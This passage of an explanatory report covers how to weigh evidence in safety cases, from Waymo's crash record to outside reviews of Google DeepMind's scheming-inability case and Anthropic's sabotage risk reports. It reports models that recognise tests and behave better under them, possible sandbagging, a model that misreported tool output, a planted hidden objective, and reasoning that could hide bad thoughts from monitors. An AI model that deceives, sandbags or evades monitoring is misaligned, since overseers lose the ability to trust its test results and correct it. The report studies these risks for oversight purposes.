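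STREAM covers only the quality of reporting, so a report could answer every question and still describe a bad test. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed et al., 2025) applies STREAM to three reports published before the standard, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each report had useful details that the others lacked, but all three gave too few examples of test material and too little detail about elicitation conditions. Without these, a reviewer can't judge the proxy task or interpret a model's failure on it.

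NIST's guidance on benchmarks is less settled. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a voluntary draft in three parts, covering how to choose a benchmark, run it, and analyse and report the results. NIST took comments until the end of March 2026, and the International Network was still citing the draft in July. According to the Princeton comment, the draft advises evaluators to qualify their claims, to consider reporting results for individual items, and to release transcripts, which it describes as an emerging practice. A companion document, NIST AI 800-3, applies a family of statistical models to the results of 22 language models. NIST reports that these statistical models often measure uncertainty more precisely than current techniques do.

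NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), where "SI" stands for superintelligence, introduced the newest draft on 24 November. Comments are open until 22 February 2027.

Behaviour evaluations and red-team reports have no equivalent of STREAM. The International Network's guide excludes both, and the European Code covers them only in general terms. A developer who wants outside review of either one has to decide for itself what to disclose. For a behaviour evaluation, the disclosure should at least include how the scenarios differ from the training data and how often the model's output mentioned that it might be in a test.

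## When do operating records, expert judgement, proofs and interpretability findings count?

Tests before release leave out most of what happens in real use, and some harms are too rare or too dangerous to test for. Developers therefore also cite records of real use, experts' estimates, mathematical proofs and analyses of a model's internal workings.

### Records of real use

An operating record, such as a usage log or a set of crash reports, documents what happened when people used the system. It can support a claim about how often harm occurs under the conditions the record covers. To interpret it, a reviewer needs to know how much use the record covers, which versions were running, how completely people reported incidents, and whether any comparison is fair.

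Suppose the bank has run its chat assistant for six months without a complaint about leaked data. Those six months might cover 3,000 conversations or three million. If the assistant revealed a customer's balance to a stranger, the customer probably wouldn't know to complain, so the bank also has to search the transcripts. The assistant may also have changed without the bank's knowledge. Lee and colleagues point out that companies often build on a model that somebody else maintains and can update without notice.

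### Waymo's crash record

Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities and publishes an unusually detailed operating record. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo compares how many crashes they had with the number average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The counts below follow from the rates and differences Waymo publishes.

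| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | about 1,023 | about 182 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | about 437 | about 80 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | about 58 | about 3 | 95% |

The human figures come from police crash records and official mileage estimates for passenger vehicles, excluding freeways. Waymo gives more weight to the parts of each city where its taxis drive most, because crash rates vary between neighbourhoods. It also raises the human injury rate, because people fail to report about 32% of injury crashes to the police, whereas Waymo must report all of its own to NHTSA, the federal road safety agency.

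A reviewer can check how much the result depends on that last correction. If Waymo divided the reported rate by 0.68, the uncorrected human rate is about 2.6 injury crashes per million miles instead of 3.77, and Waymo's rate of 0.67 is still about 74% lower.

Other choices are harder to check. Waymo leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, to match how police count vehicles. If a driver swerved around a stopped Waymo taxi and hit a wall, Waymo would not count the crash. Waymo also can't adjust for time of day, because the human mileage figures are annual averages. The overall figure also combines crash types with very different results. Waymo had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes.

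*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026) is an independent comparison by a research institute that American insurers fund. It covers crashes from 2021 to 2024, when Waymo drove about 50 million driverless miles. The institute removed hundreds of duplicate records, then excluded about a quarter of the reported crashes for reasons such as the automation being off or no real crash having occurred. The remaining 736 crashes involved several companies, and the institute judged that people would have reported only 22% of them to the police.

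On that basis, Waymo had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes. The results for police-reportable crashes ranged from 76% fewer in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. The injury figure is close to Waymo's own, but the two analyses are not fully independent because both use Waymo's crash reports and the mileage it chooses to publish. Other companies don't publish their mileage, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates.

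Together, these results strongly support the claim that Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes than human drivers on the city streets where they operate. They are much weaker evidence about rare events. If Waymo had three serious crashes, the same underlying rate could have produced anywhere from about one to nine by chance, so the true reduction could be anywhere from 85% to 99%. Waymo also marks a crash's severity as unknown when it can't get the police report in time, and three such crashes could double the count.

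Waymo gives no separate result for deaths because it has not driven far enough. In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far a fleet would have to drive to show that its death rate was no higher than the American average of 1.09 per 100 million miles. With no deaths, it would need 275 million miles for 95% confidence, slightly more than Waymo had driven by June. One death would raise that to about 435 million.

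### New software and unfamiliar roads

Waymo's analysis pools every software release. According to Quartz (2026), Waymo's cars had driven over 220 million miles through March, so they drove about 50 million in the following three months. Recent software therefore accounts for a large share of the total, but each new release starts with no record of its own. In its first 5 million miles, a release as safe as the fleet average would have about three injury crashes, and one twice as dangerous would have about seven. Even seven crashes wouldn't establish that a release was more dangerous than average, since the safer release would have that many or more about one time in twenty.

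Waymo also had too few freeway miles to include. In November 2026, California restricted its permit after deciding that its driverless freeway operations posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). The cars had repeatedly driven into construction zones. Waymo had already recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles over similar problems in June (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). It then recalled all 4,488 (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

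Waymo said the closed-lane incidents caused no collisions or injuries, so a crash count would have missed them even if it had included freeways. A developer should therefore also record near misses and broken traffic rules.

The dates of software changes matter too. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) describes a federal investigation into Waymo cars that passed stopped school buses. Waymo had issued a software update to prevent this in late 2025, but most of the violations happened after the company said it had installed the update. Without the date of the update, an investigator could not have told which violations happened after it.

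### How Waymo grades its evidence

Waymo uses predictions to decide whether a new release is safe enough before releasing it. It uses its crash record only afterwards, to check whether its methods work. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) lists twelve criteria for the decision, including the predicted collision rate, compliance with traffic rules, and how often the car stops where it shouldn't. One criterion compares the car's performance in dangerous situations with that of a reference driver, such as a model of a sober driver who is watching the hazard.

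Favarò and colleagues at Waymo don't think anyone can yet combine all the risks of such a complex system into one number. They argue that no single method covers everything, so staff weigh the results of different methods together. The paper omits the numerical targets, so an outsider can't tell whether a release passed easily or barely.

As part of its safety case, Waymo assesses whether these methods deserve trust, a process it calls a Case Credibility Assessment. Assessors check from the top down whether each criterion is reasonable and whether the criteria together are enough. They also check from the bottom up how rigorously each method produced its evidence and whether the analysis covered the situations that matter. The safety case also has columns for limitations and counter-arguments, where the writer must explain why Waymo rejected the alternatives.

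*Assessing a Safety Case* (Schnelle, Favaro and colleagues, 2025) describes how to score the support for each claim. "Procedural support" measures whether the company has formally specified a process, and "implementation support" measures whether it can show that staff follow it. Assessors score the status of the evidence separately. Suppose a company has a good written rule that staff must investigate every near miss, but they investigated only half last year. The claim would score well for procedure and badly for implementation, and a single combined grade would hide the difference.

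Waymo mainly uses the scores internally to decide what to improve, and Schnelle and colleagues don't treat them as conclusive. A high score means that a claim has good support, but it doesn't measure how often the car will crash.

### Expert judgement

When data are missing, a developer can ask experts for an estimate. The bank might ask fraud specialists how long a skilled thief would take to get past its safeguards. Expert judgement also enters a safety case without a formal survey. *SCAV'18* (2018) reports that participants in a workshop on self-driving cars observed that safety cases typically represent the judgements of expert committees, and that both the evidence and the reasoning can introduce uncertainty.

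A safety case has to identify who gave each expert estimate. After the space shuttle *Challenger* broke up in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the investigating commission, found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 per flight among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among management. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights. A safety case that cited "NASA experts" for the managers' figure would have understated the risk by a factor of more than a thousand and hidden the engineers' disagreement from reviewers.

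Structured elicitation is a set of procedures for collecting such estimates in a way that others can check. One of them, Cooke's Classical Model, also measures how good the experts are. It uses "seed questions", whose answers the organisers know but the experts don't. For each question, an expert gives a low, a middle and a high value. The expert should think the truth has a 5% chance of being below the low value, a 50% chance of being below the middle one, and a 95% chance of being below the high one.

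If the expert judges uncertainty well, about 18 of 20 true answers will fall within the range between the low and high values. The calibration score is the probability that an expert who judged uncertainty perfectly would do at least as badly as this expert by chance. The table shows the score for 20 independent questions, assuming the true answers outside the range are split evenly above and below it.

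| True answers outside the expert's range | Calibration score |
|---|---|
| 2 of 20 | 1.00 |
| 4 of 20 | 0.62 |
| 6 of 20 | 0.10 |
| 10 of 20 | 0.0001 |

An expert could get a good calibration score by giving uselessly wide ranges. The method therefore multiplies this score by a second one that rewards narrow ranges, and uses the product to weight each expert's answers to the real questions.

*Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices* (2019) reports experts' estimates of future changes in food prices, so an independent facilitator based the seed questions on past changes. The experts answered confidentially, and the researchers kept names off the individual results to limit the influence of colleagues.

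*Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) discusses a comparison in which Cooke's weighting scored higher than equal weighting in 44 of 45 cases. The comparison favoured Cooke's method because it used the same seed questions to set the weights and to judge the result. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross Validation for the Classical Model of Structured Expert Judgment*, set the weights with some of the questions and tested them on the rest. Cooke's weighting still had the better combined score in 26 of 33 studies. Its ranges were much narrower than those from equal weighting, but less well calibrated. For a safety claim, ranges that are too narrow may do more harm than ones that are too wide, so a reviewer should ask for the results from both weightings.

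*A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites advice that Cooke's classical method probably needs more than ten seed questions. Closely related questions provide less information than their number suggests, just as ten variants of one street scene provide less than ten separate tests would. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) proposes a correction for this.

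Seed questions about catastrophic harm from advanced AI are hard to find because there are few past cases with known answers. Organisers could ask about past test scores or how long earlier safeguards lasted, but someone who answers those questions well may not be good at estimating the chance of a disaster. Reviewers' own judgement needs protection too. Barrett and colleagues suggest that reviewers decide how much risk remains, and which parts of a safety case are weakest, before they read the developer's opinion.

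### Formal proofs

A formal proof shows that a precisely stated property always holds for a mathematical model of a system. The record must state the property, the assumptions, and the tools that produced or checked the proof. It also needs evidence that the model matches the release in use and that the assumptions hold for that release.

When a device joins a Wi-Fi network protected by WPA2, the standard that most networks used, the two sides agree on a secret key and the device installs it. Researchers had proved that the key stayed secret, but not that the device would install it only once. In 2017, the security researchers Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens found that an attacker could replay a message to make the device install the same key again. This reset a counter whose values must never repeat, which made it possible to decrypt some of the traffic. The proof was sound, but it did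 not support the claim that the connection was secure.

A proof may also rely on assumptions that the running system breaks. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca et al., 2017) found 16 bugs in three systems whose developers had proved them correct. The bugs were in the specifications, the verification tools, and the unproved code that connected the systems to the rest of the computer. None was in the proved protocols.

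Proofs about neural networks have a similar weakness. A verification tool may treat arithmetic as exact, while a real computer rounds its numbers. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) constructed images that a network misclassified even though a tool had certified that it would not.

To support sub-claim A with a proof about its access-control code, the bank would have to show that the live system runs exactly that code and that the assistant has no other route to the data, such as old transcripts in a search index. The second condition is an ordinary engineering question that requires inspecting the system. Proving that the assistant never reveals a balance in conversation would be much harder, because nobody can list every sentence that reveals one.

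### Findings from inside a model

Interpretability researchers study the numbers inside a model to find out how it produces its answers. For example, they may find a pattern of activity that appears when the model reads text that looks like a test. This could help detect when a model recognises a test without saying so, which transcripts can't show.

Finding a pattern in a model doesn't prove that the pattern affects the model's behaviour. A car's brake lights come on when it brakes, but removing the bulbs won't stop it from braking. Researchers therefore change the pattern and check whether the behaviour changes as they predicted.

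*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment on a version of Anthropic's Claude. When the researchers asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a pattern associated with Texas appeared inside the model before it answered "Austin". When they replaced that pattern with the one for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

For a safety case, researchers should also disturb a random pattern by the same amount, because any large disturbance might change the answer. They should repeat the experiment on prompts they did not use to find the pattern, and check that the change hasn't just made the model incoherent. The record should state the model version, how many patterns the researchers examined, and how much of the behaviour their explanation leaves out.

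Anthropic used this approach in its safety assessment of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. The model's output often referred to being tested, so its good behaviour might have depended on recognising the tests. Researchers suppressed internal patterns connected with recognising tests and ran some of the tests again. Misbehaviour increased in some cases, although Anthropic still judged the model better aligned than its predecessors. This made the original results weaker evidence about behaviour in real use, and a reviewer would want to know how much misbehaviour increased.

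In February 2026, Anthropic's assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 used interpretability methods to investigate why the model sometimes misreported a tool's output, a fault that staff had already seen. It is much harder to use interpretability to show that a model has no dangerous goals, because a search that finds none is good evidence only if the method would have been likely to detect them.

Developers can measure how well auditing methods find problems by testing them on a model with a known problem. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three teams had access to the model's internal workings and training data, and all three succeeded. The fourth could only send the model messages, and it failed. The experiment supports giving auditors more access, but it doesn't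 isolate the value of interpretability, because the successful teams could also search the training data. A goal that researchers planted may also be easier to find than one that arose by accident.

Interpretability methods still explain only part of what a model does. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported in 2025 that a popular method for finding patterns inside models was worse at detecting harmful requests than a much simpler one. Lee and colleagues doubt that anyone can yet base a safety argument on a component-by-component understanding of a large neural network. For now, a developer can reasonably use an interpretability finding to support or challenge a specific reading of a test result, but the finding would be weak as the only evidence that the model is safe.

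### Evidence about the process

Safety engineers also require process evidence, such as staff training records, design reviews and configuration control (tracking every version and approving every change). Testing the finished product can't replace this evidence, because testers check only for the faults they thought of, and only in the version they tested.

Boeing's safety analysis for the 737 MAX did not keep up with the design. In 2019, Dominic Gates reported in *The Seattle Times* that the analysis Boeing sent to the regulator described a flight-control system that could move the aircraft's horizontal tail by at most 0.6 degrees at a time. Engineers raised the limit to 2.5 degrees after test flights. The system contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people. Anyone who compared the analysis with the current design could have seen the mismatch.

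Much of the other evidence depends on the competence of the people who produced it. If the bank's engineers had never worked on access control, a reviewer would have more reason to suspect faults outside the paths they tested. A list of qualifications is weak evidence by itself, so the reviewer could also look at what those engineers found when they reviewed earlier systems.

Process evidence can also make a test result much more informative. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that regulators start with some confidence that aircraft software has few or no critical faults, because of how engineers developed it. Suppose this confidence is 95%, and the software then runs for 1,000 hours without failing. The chance that it runs for another 1,000 hours without failing is at least 98.7%, even on the least favourable assumption about how often faulty software would fail. Littlewood and Strigini put this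 chance at 50% for an observer with no prior knowledge.

The calculation is only as reliable as the 95% figure, which nobody could justify for a large language model. Process evidence can still show that the tests cover the current release and that staff dealt with the problems they found.

Outside auditors can check some of this without testing the product. In 2025, the German inspection company TÜV SÜD audited how Waymo manages its safety case. The auditors reviewed Waymo's policies and interviewed its staff, according to a company statement reprinted by CleanTechnica (2025). EVMagz reports that the programme met an industry guide and an international standard on assurance. The audit is evidence that Waymo has a system for producing and checking its safety case. It would not show whether the cars recognise a closed freeway lane, and the recalls came the following year.

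A reviewer with less time than TÜV SÜD could pick one recent change at random and follow it through the records. For the bank, this might be the repair that removed the assistant's access to closed accounts. She would then look for the approval, the new release number and the repeated tests. If the engineers can't find the approval, she should ask how many other changes have no recorded approval.

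## What have outside reviewers found when they weighed real evidence?

Few outsiders have worked through a developer's safety argument for an advanced AI model and published what they found. When Barrett and colleagues reviewed a Google DeepMind safety case in April 2026, the closest related work that they knew of was METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. Barrett's team worked almost entirely from public papers, while METR could question Anthropic and read passages the company kept from the public.

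### Google DeepMind's argument

The safety case is about scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developer did not intend. Researchers at Google DeepMind argued in 2025 that Gemini 2.5 Pro, used inside the company, lacked the abilities to cause severe harm by scheming. They reasoned that a model would need both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and basic situational awareness, which means knowing enough about itself and its surroundings to act on that knowledge.

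The researchers cited earlier literature and their own threat analysis to show that a model needs both stealth and situational awareness. They used five proxy tasks for stealth and eleven for situational awareness to show that Gemini 2.5 Pro falls short.

Barrett and colleagues found much to praise. Because the claim is about inability, Google DeepMind did not have to prove that the model had good intentions, which is harder. The reviewers thought the argument was clearly presented and the tests were thoughtful, and they commended the researchers for releasing the tests. The paper was also unusually open about its possible defeaters, and about half of those on the reviewers' final list came from it.

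### Six people, one day a week

The six members of the review team each spent about a day a week on the review for three months, a total of roughly four person-months. Between them they knew safety engineering, AI governance, machine learning and model evaluation, though some had never worked on a safety case. Google DeepMind clarified its main claim before the project began and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end.

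Each member first read the paper alone and wrote down doubts, so that nobody would just adopt a colleague's view. Two members then checked the logic, each taking one branch of the argument and criticising the other's work. Others read the cited literature, weighed the test results or built "counter-cases", structured arguments that the evidence does not justify the conclusion. The team set out to show that the system was not safe to use, to counter the developer's natural wish to show that it was.

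The team credits its method, Assurance 2.0, with revealing the problems. But many of the problems were already in the members' first notes, and the more experienced members spotted more. One of the reviewers, Robin Bloomfield, co-created Assurance 2.0. The project had no comparison group, so its results can't establish how much the method added to what six capable readers would have noticed anyway.

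### What the reviewers could not find

Before weighing any test results, the reviewers wanted to know what decision the safety case supported. They could not tell whether Google DeepMind had used it to approve Gemini 2.5 Pro or had published it as research. They judged it by the standard for a release decision, which may be harsh if it was only research. They say the gaps they found reflect the state of the whole field.

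The paper did not define "severe harm", so the team defined it as losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties from one incident. "Internal deployment" was also unclear. It could mean deployment within Google DeepMind alone or across all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees.

The gap that weakened the evidence most was the undefined system boundary. In use, a model comes with instructions, memory, tools, monitors and people who check its work. The reviewers diagrammed such a system with eleven components, but the awareness tests covered only the language model. A model with memory might learn about its surroundings over many sessions, but most of the tests lasted only one.

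The safety case also lacked evidence incorporation, the step that explains why a finding supports its claim. For instance, the researchers claimed that the proxy tasks reflect the stealth a model would need in reality, and they attached evaluation material directly to that claim with no argument connecting the two.

The paper cited "expert consensus" that severe harm requires at least basic situational awareness. The reviewers read the sources and found support for a weaker claim, that situational awareness comes in degrees and matters for safety. One source also discusses failures that require no awareness.

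The other label, "threat modelling and examples", appeared under the claim that people subject to ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm. The reviewers found only a short paragraph comparing AI systems with employees. They offered counterexamples that required no stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because of a bad software release.

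Knight Capital's loss is below the reviewers' own threshold of $1 billion, so only CrowdStrike counts. The claim in Google DeepMind's diagram was about harm of any kind, which includes accidents, though Google DeepMind could reply that an accident is not scheming. The obvious fix would be to narrow the claim.

### Eleven tests that were nearly three

Nine of the eleven awareness tests depended on the model noticing that it could not finish its task without changing a configuration file. The other two involved repairing a broken tool and finding information in logs. The reviewers therefore counted about three distinct tests.

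Even those three tests did not measure awareness alone, because a model could fail them by giving up early or using its tools badly. Google DeepMind divides awareness into knowing facts about language models, using those facts and seeking new ones, but the safety case did not argue that the tests covered all three abilities.

The five stealth tests also varied in their value as evidence. Two gave real support to the claim that the model lacked the ability. A long strategy task gave little support, because poor planning would also explain the model's failure. The reviewers judged the other two to be weak evidence against the claim, and thought one of them measured persuasion more than stealth.

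Overall, the reviewers found moderate support for the narrow claims that Gemini 2.5 Pro does not robustly show top-level stealth on these tasks or reliably show the particular aware behaviour the tasks measure. They found only weak support for the broad claims the safety case needs, which are that the model lacks the stealth and awareness that would matter in real use.

The researchers had also not ruled out sandbagging. They expected their conclusion to hold for immediate successors within four months, while the company would be working to improve planning and awareness because these make its products more useful.

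### From test results to odds

Barrett and colleagues weighed evidence by asking how much more likely a result would be if the claim were true than if it were false. For a claim *C* and evidence *E*, the answer is the likelihood ratio:

P(*E* | *C*) / P(*E* | not *C*)

By Bayes' theorem, the odds on the claim after the test equal the odds before it multiplied by this ratio. If the ratio is 1, the odds don't change, so the result is not evidence for the claim, however impressive the test.

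Suppose the claim is that a model lacks situational awareness, and the evidence is that it failed a test for it. To use invented numbers, a model without awareness fails the test 95% of the time, and a model with awareness fails it 40% of the time, perhaps because the testers prompted it badly. A failure is then 0.95/0.40, or 2.375, times as likely if the model lacks awareness as if it has it.

If the model fails eleven independent tests, the odds that it lacks awareness rise by a factor of 2.375¹¹, or about 13,600. Someone who began with even odds would be more than 99.99% sure. If the eleven tests amount to only three independent ones, the factor is 2.375³, or about 13, and the same person should be about 93% sure. A sceptic who began at nine to one against the claim would reach 99.9% with eleven independent tests but only 60% with three.

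The answer also depends heavily on the 40%, which is the hardest number to know.

| Chance that a model with awareness fails each test | Ratio per test | Odds multiplied by, if eleven tests are independent | Odds multiplied by, if three are distinct | Confidence in the claim after three, from even odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 2.38 | 13,600 | 13 | 93% |
| 70% | 1.36 | 29 | 2.5 | 71% |
| 90% | 1.06 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 54% |

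The bottom row shows how the same failures can support a narrow claim and barely affect a broad one. Suppose a model becomes aware of its surroundings only when it has a memory. On tests without memory, it would fail almost as often as a model that never becomes aware, so its failures are very weak evidence of what it would do with memory.

### Why the reviewers gave no number

Barrett and colleagues used five verbal grades (strong, moderate or weak confirmation, mixed or neutral, and disconfirmation) rather than figures like these, because they thought the probabilities were too subjective and the tests overlapped too much. A more precise total would also not settle their main disputes with the safety case, which were about whether the tests measured the right thing and whether the results carried over to real use. The two members who did the weighing said it forced them to look at the evidence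 from different angles, but that its outputs were not directly useful.

Their caution fits an older critique. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016) examined twelve ways of calculating how confident a reader should be in a whole safety case. Five used Bayesian networks, which link many probabilities. Six used Dempster–Shafer theory or a related theory, which also tracks how much is unknown. One used weighted averages.

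Graydon and Holloway tried to reproduce each technique's published example, then looked for a case, usually a small variation on that example, in which the technique gave an implausible answer. They found such a case for nine of the twelve techniques. Only two of the techniques had been assessed empirically, and most were supported by a single illustration with a believable result.

Such a calculation can go wrong. In one technique's example, confidence that software computes correctly is a weighted average of confidence in its specification and confidence in a proof. With equal weights, a perfect proof based on a completely wrong specification would still produce half the maximum confidence, though it gives no reason to trust the software.

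A counterexample does not show that a technique is worse than unaided judgement. Graydon and Holloway accept that someone might show the technique does better on average, but only with controlled experiments or historical studies. They conclude that nobody should recommend these techniques for deciding whether to put a critical system into service until such work exists.

Verbal grades are not obviously better tested than ratios, since nobody has shown that two teams would both call the stealth evidence "moderate". A ratio for a single claim at least exposes the assumption that matters, and a developer could check the 40% by running the tests on a model known to have the ability. I am much more wary of a single score for a whole safety case.

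### METR and Anthropic

METR has reviewed three of Anthropic's arguments about the risks of its Claude models. It accepted the conclusion each time, but its criticism of the evidence grew sharper.

| | October 2025 | March 2026 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | Automated research by Claude Opus 4.6 or weaker models |
| Access | Unredacted report, internal review, sample data, written answers, one staff interview | Unredacted report, draft internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions | Supplementary document with survey questions and monitoring results, plus earlier material |
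| Main disagreement | The model might act on simple misaligned thoughts without writing them down | The model might recognise tests, and little evidence set an upper limit on its abilities | A staff survey could not support the conclusion |
| View of Anthropic's conclusion | Agreed | Agreed | Agreed, but called the report's evidence inadequate |

For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR sent Anthropic an "assurance checklist" of assumptions the review relied on. One was that training had not penalised the model for writing about deception or other bad behaviour in its reasoning. Monitors read that reasoning, and if training has taught a model to leave such thoughts out, their absence is much weaker evidence of safety.

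Anthropic first said that any such training pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, the company investigated further, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. This is the clearest case so far of an outsider uncovering local knowledge that mattered, which even the people answering for the developer had not known. A team working from a public paper could have listed the assumption but would have had no way to learn that it was doubtful.

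METR also wanted to check Anthropic's answers by interviewing employees who had not seen them, but it managed only one interview, which revealed no substantial inconsistency. METR could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing had gone into the newer models.

An earlier draft of the review listed six significant and 17 minor issues, and the final version listed three significant and nine minor ones. Anthropic had dealt with many of the original issues, and some of the issues in the final version were new.

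### A survey of sixteen people

Older tests had become too easy for Claude Opus 4.6, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of its own staff to judge whether the model could do the work of an entry-level researcher. Anthropic reported that none of the 16 participants thought the model could be made to do so within three months.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) pointed out that five participants had originally answered otherwise. Three thought it was likely, and two thought it was already possible. Anthropic followed up with those five and reported that all had changed their answers. METR worried that the follow-up might have pressured them.

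The May review, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), examined the survey itself. Anthropic had by then told METR that one of the five never directly answered the question, so the accurate result was fifteen negative answers and one missing. The lowest answer employees could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". An employee who saw a 45% chance would have given the same answer as one who saw no chance, yet Anthropic was using the survey to argue that the risk was very low.

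The wording may also have influenced respondents. The survey's introduction described it as one of the main inputs for ruling a danger threshold in or out, and its key table covered abilities "that we don't expect to see". METR recommended neutral wording, more participants, and an option below 1%. It also objected to the reasoning that followed the survey, because AI could greatly speed up research without completely replacing researchers, who could still set the direction.

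METR (2026) would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied on Anthropic's evidence alone. It agreed because its own tests also supported the conclusion, as did months of public use without reports of the model automating a key field of research. That use came after the release, so it could not have supported the decision to release the model. A review that finishes in May can show the public whether an argument made in February was sound, but it comes too late to stop a bad launch.

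METR published two versions of each of its 2026 reviews, one on the original report and one on the revised or expected text, so readers can see which faults Anthropic fixed. In March, Anthropic's revisions removed two significant issues and six minor ones.

Anthropic also had the right to veto publication of both 2026 reviews, a right that METR disclosed and wants to end. The May review's criticisms show that the veto did not guarantee praise. But readers can't know whether a developer with a veto has suppressed another review.

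Anthropic's August 2026 report apparently had no external review at first. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes that the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust could request one but had not done so.

### Evidence the public can't see

Some evidence has to stay private because it would help competitors or attackers. METR judged Anthropic's redactions by how much was removed, the reasons given, how the company's interests weighed against the public's, and whether the hidden text affected any of METR's disagreements. The public versions marked each redaction where it occurred, so readers knew that nothing else had been removed.

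In 2025, METR thought the redactions were justified but asked for a public summary of the redacted explanation of how Anthropic had ruled out a dramatic jump in ability between two models. Anthropic then described in the public report what kind of estimate it had shared. In March 2026 there were five redactions, and METR thought the company could have released some information from one of them with little downside.

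Anthropic also privately gave METR information that the report neither included nor marked as redacted, and METR did not assess whether it was right to leave it out. For example, Anthropic disclosed that an experiment on whether the model could complete suspicious side tasks unnoticed had methodological problems and probably overstated the model's ability. This slightly reduced METR's worry about that result, but slightly increased its suspicion that other experiments had undetected faults.

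A reviewer can at least tell the public whether the redacted material matters. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), from a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, opens with a statement that, except where noted, no further redacted information was important to its conclusions.

Barrett and colleagues ask developers who can't publish an item to state that it exists, explain its role in the argument, and let trusted reviewers see it under controlled conditions. They also list what a developer should supply, including:

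- the decision the case supports, and whether the case is a real justification or a research exercise
- the exact system, including its tools, memory, monitors and human overseers, and who will use it for what
- the full design of each evaluation, with prompts, thresholds, the reasons for those thresholds, human baselines and any measures against sandbagging
- the hazards identified, the target level of risk and the risk that remains
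- the parts of the argument the developer thinks weakest, and the evidence that would overturn it
- the changes to the model or its use that would make the case invalid
- typical logs, and examples of failures and near misses

Ideally, reviewers could also run tests themselves. For example, the bank could not publish six months of real customer conversations, but it could let the reviewer search them in its offices. It could then publish the search method and the number of leaks, and let her say publicly whether anything she read contradicted the bank's summary.

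### How much access is enough?

Reviewers often have little time. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access as a short way to report what an evaluator was able to do.

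| Level | Access to the model | Information | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Send messages and read the output | Minimal | A minor update or a low-risk model |
| AL2 | Also see some internal data, such as the probabilities of possible next words | Substantial | A significant jump in ability |
| AL3 | Full access, including internal activity and further training | Comprehensive | A step change in ability, or a release that depends on the results |

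The European Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't define what that means in practice. Charnock and colleagues interpret their access levels as matching the three standards it mentions, which range from current best practice to more innovative methods.

Deeper access carries risks. Word probabilities can help someone work out a model's size and design, and an evaluator could misuse a version of the model that never refuses. Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage most of these risks with measures common in other industries, such as temporary accounts, records of every file opened, and rooms where reviewers read documents on site.

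Access is only part of what makes an audit convincing. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) grade how far readers can rely on an audit's conclusions. At the lowest level, which they consider the peak of current practice, auditors still depend heavily on what the company tells them. They recommend that the leading companies move soon to the second level, where auditors see more private information and examine the whole organisation. At the fourth level, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. Nobody can yet audit at either of the top two levels.

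METR's 2025 review shows why these grades would help. Its conclusions rested partly on Anthropic's answers and one interview, and a stated grade would let readers see this at once. Brundage and colleagues also want findings to expire automatically when a key assumption stops being true. Some of these researchers work at METR and Apollo Research, which stand to gain from more auditing, though that work is also how they know current practice.

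*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) explains that even a company's own auditors can offer only "limited assurance" if their access falls below a minimum. An auditor who can read the company's rules on testing but not its test records can report what the company intends, but not whether it works.

### Language models as reviewers

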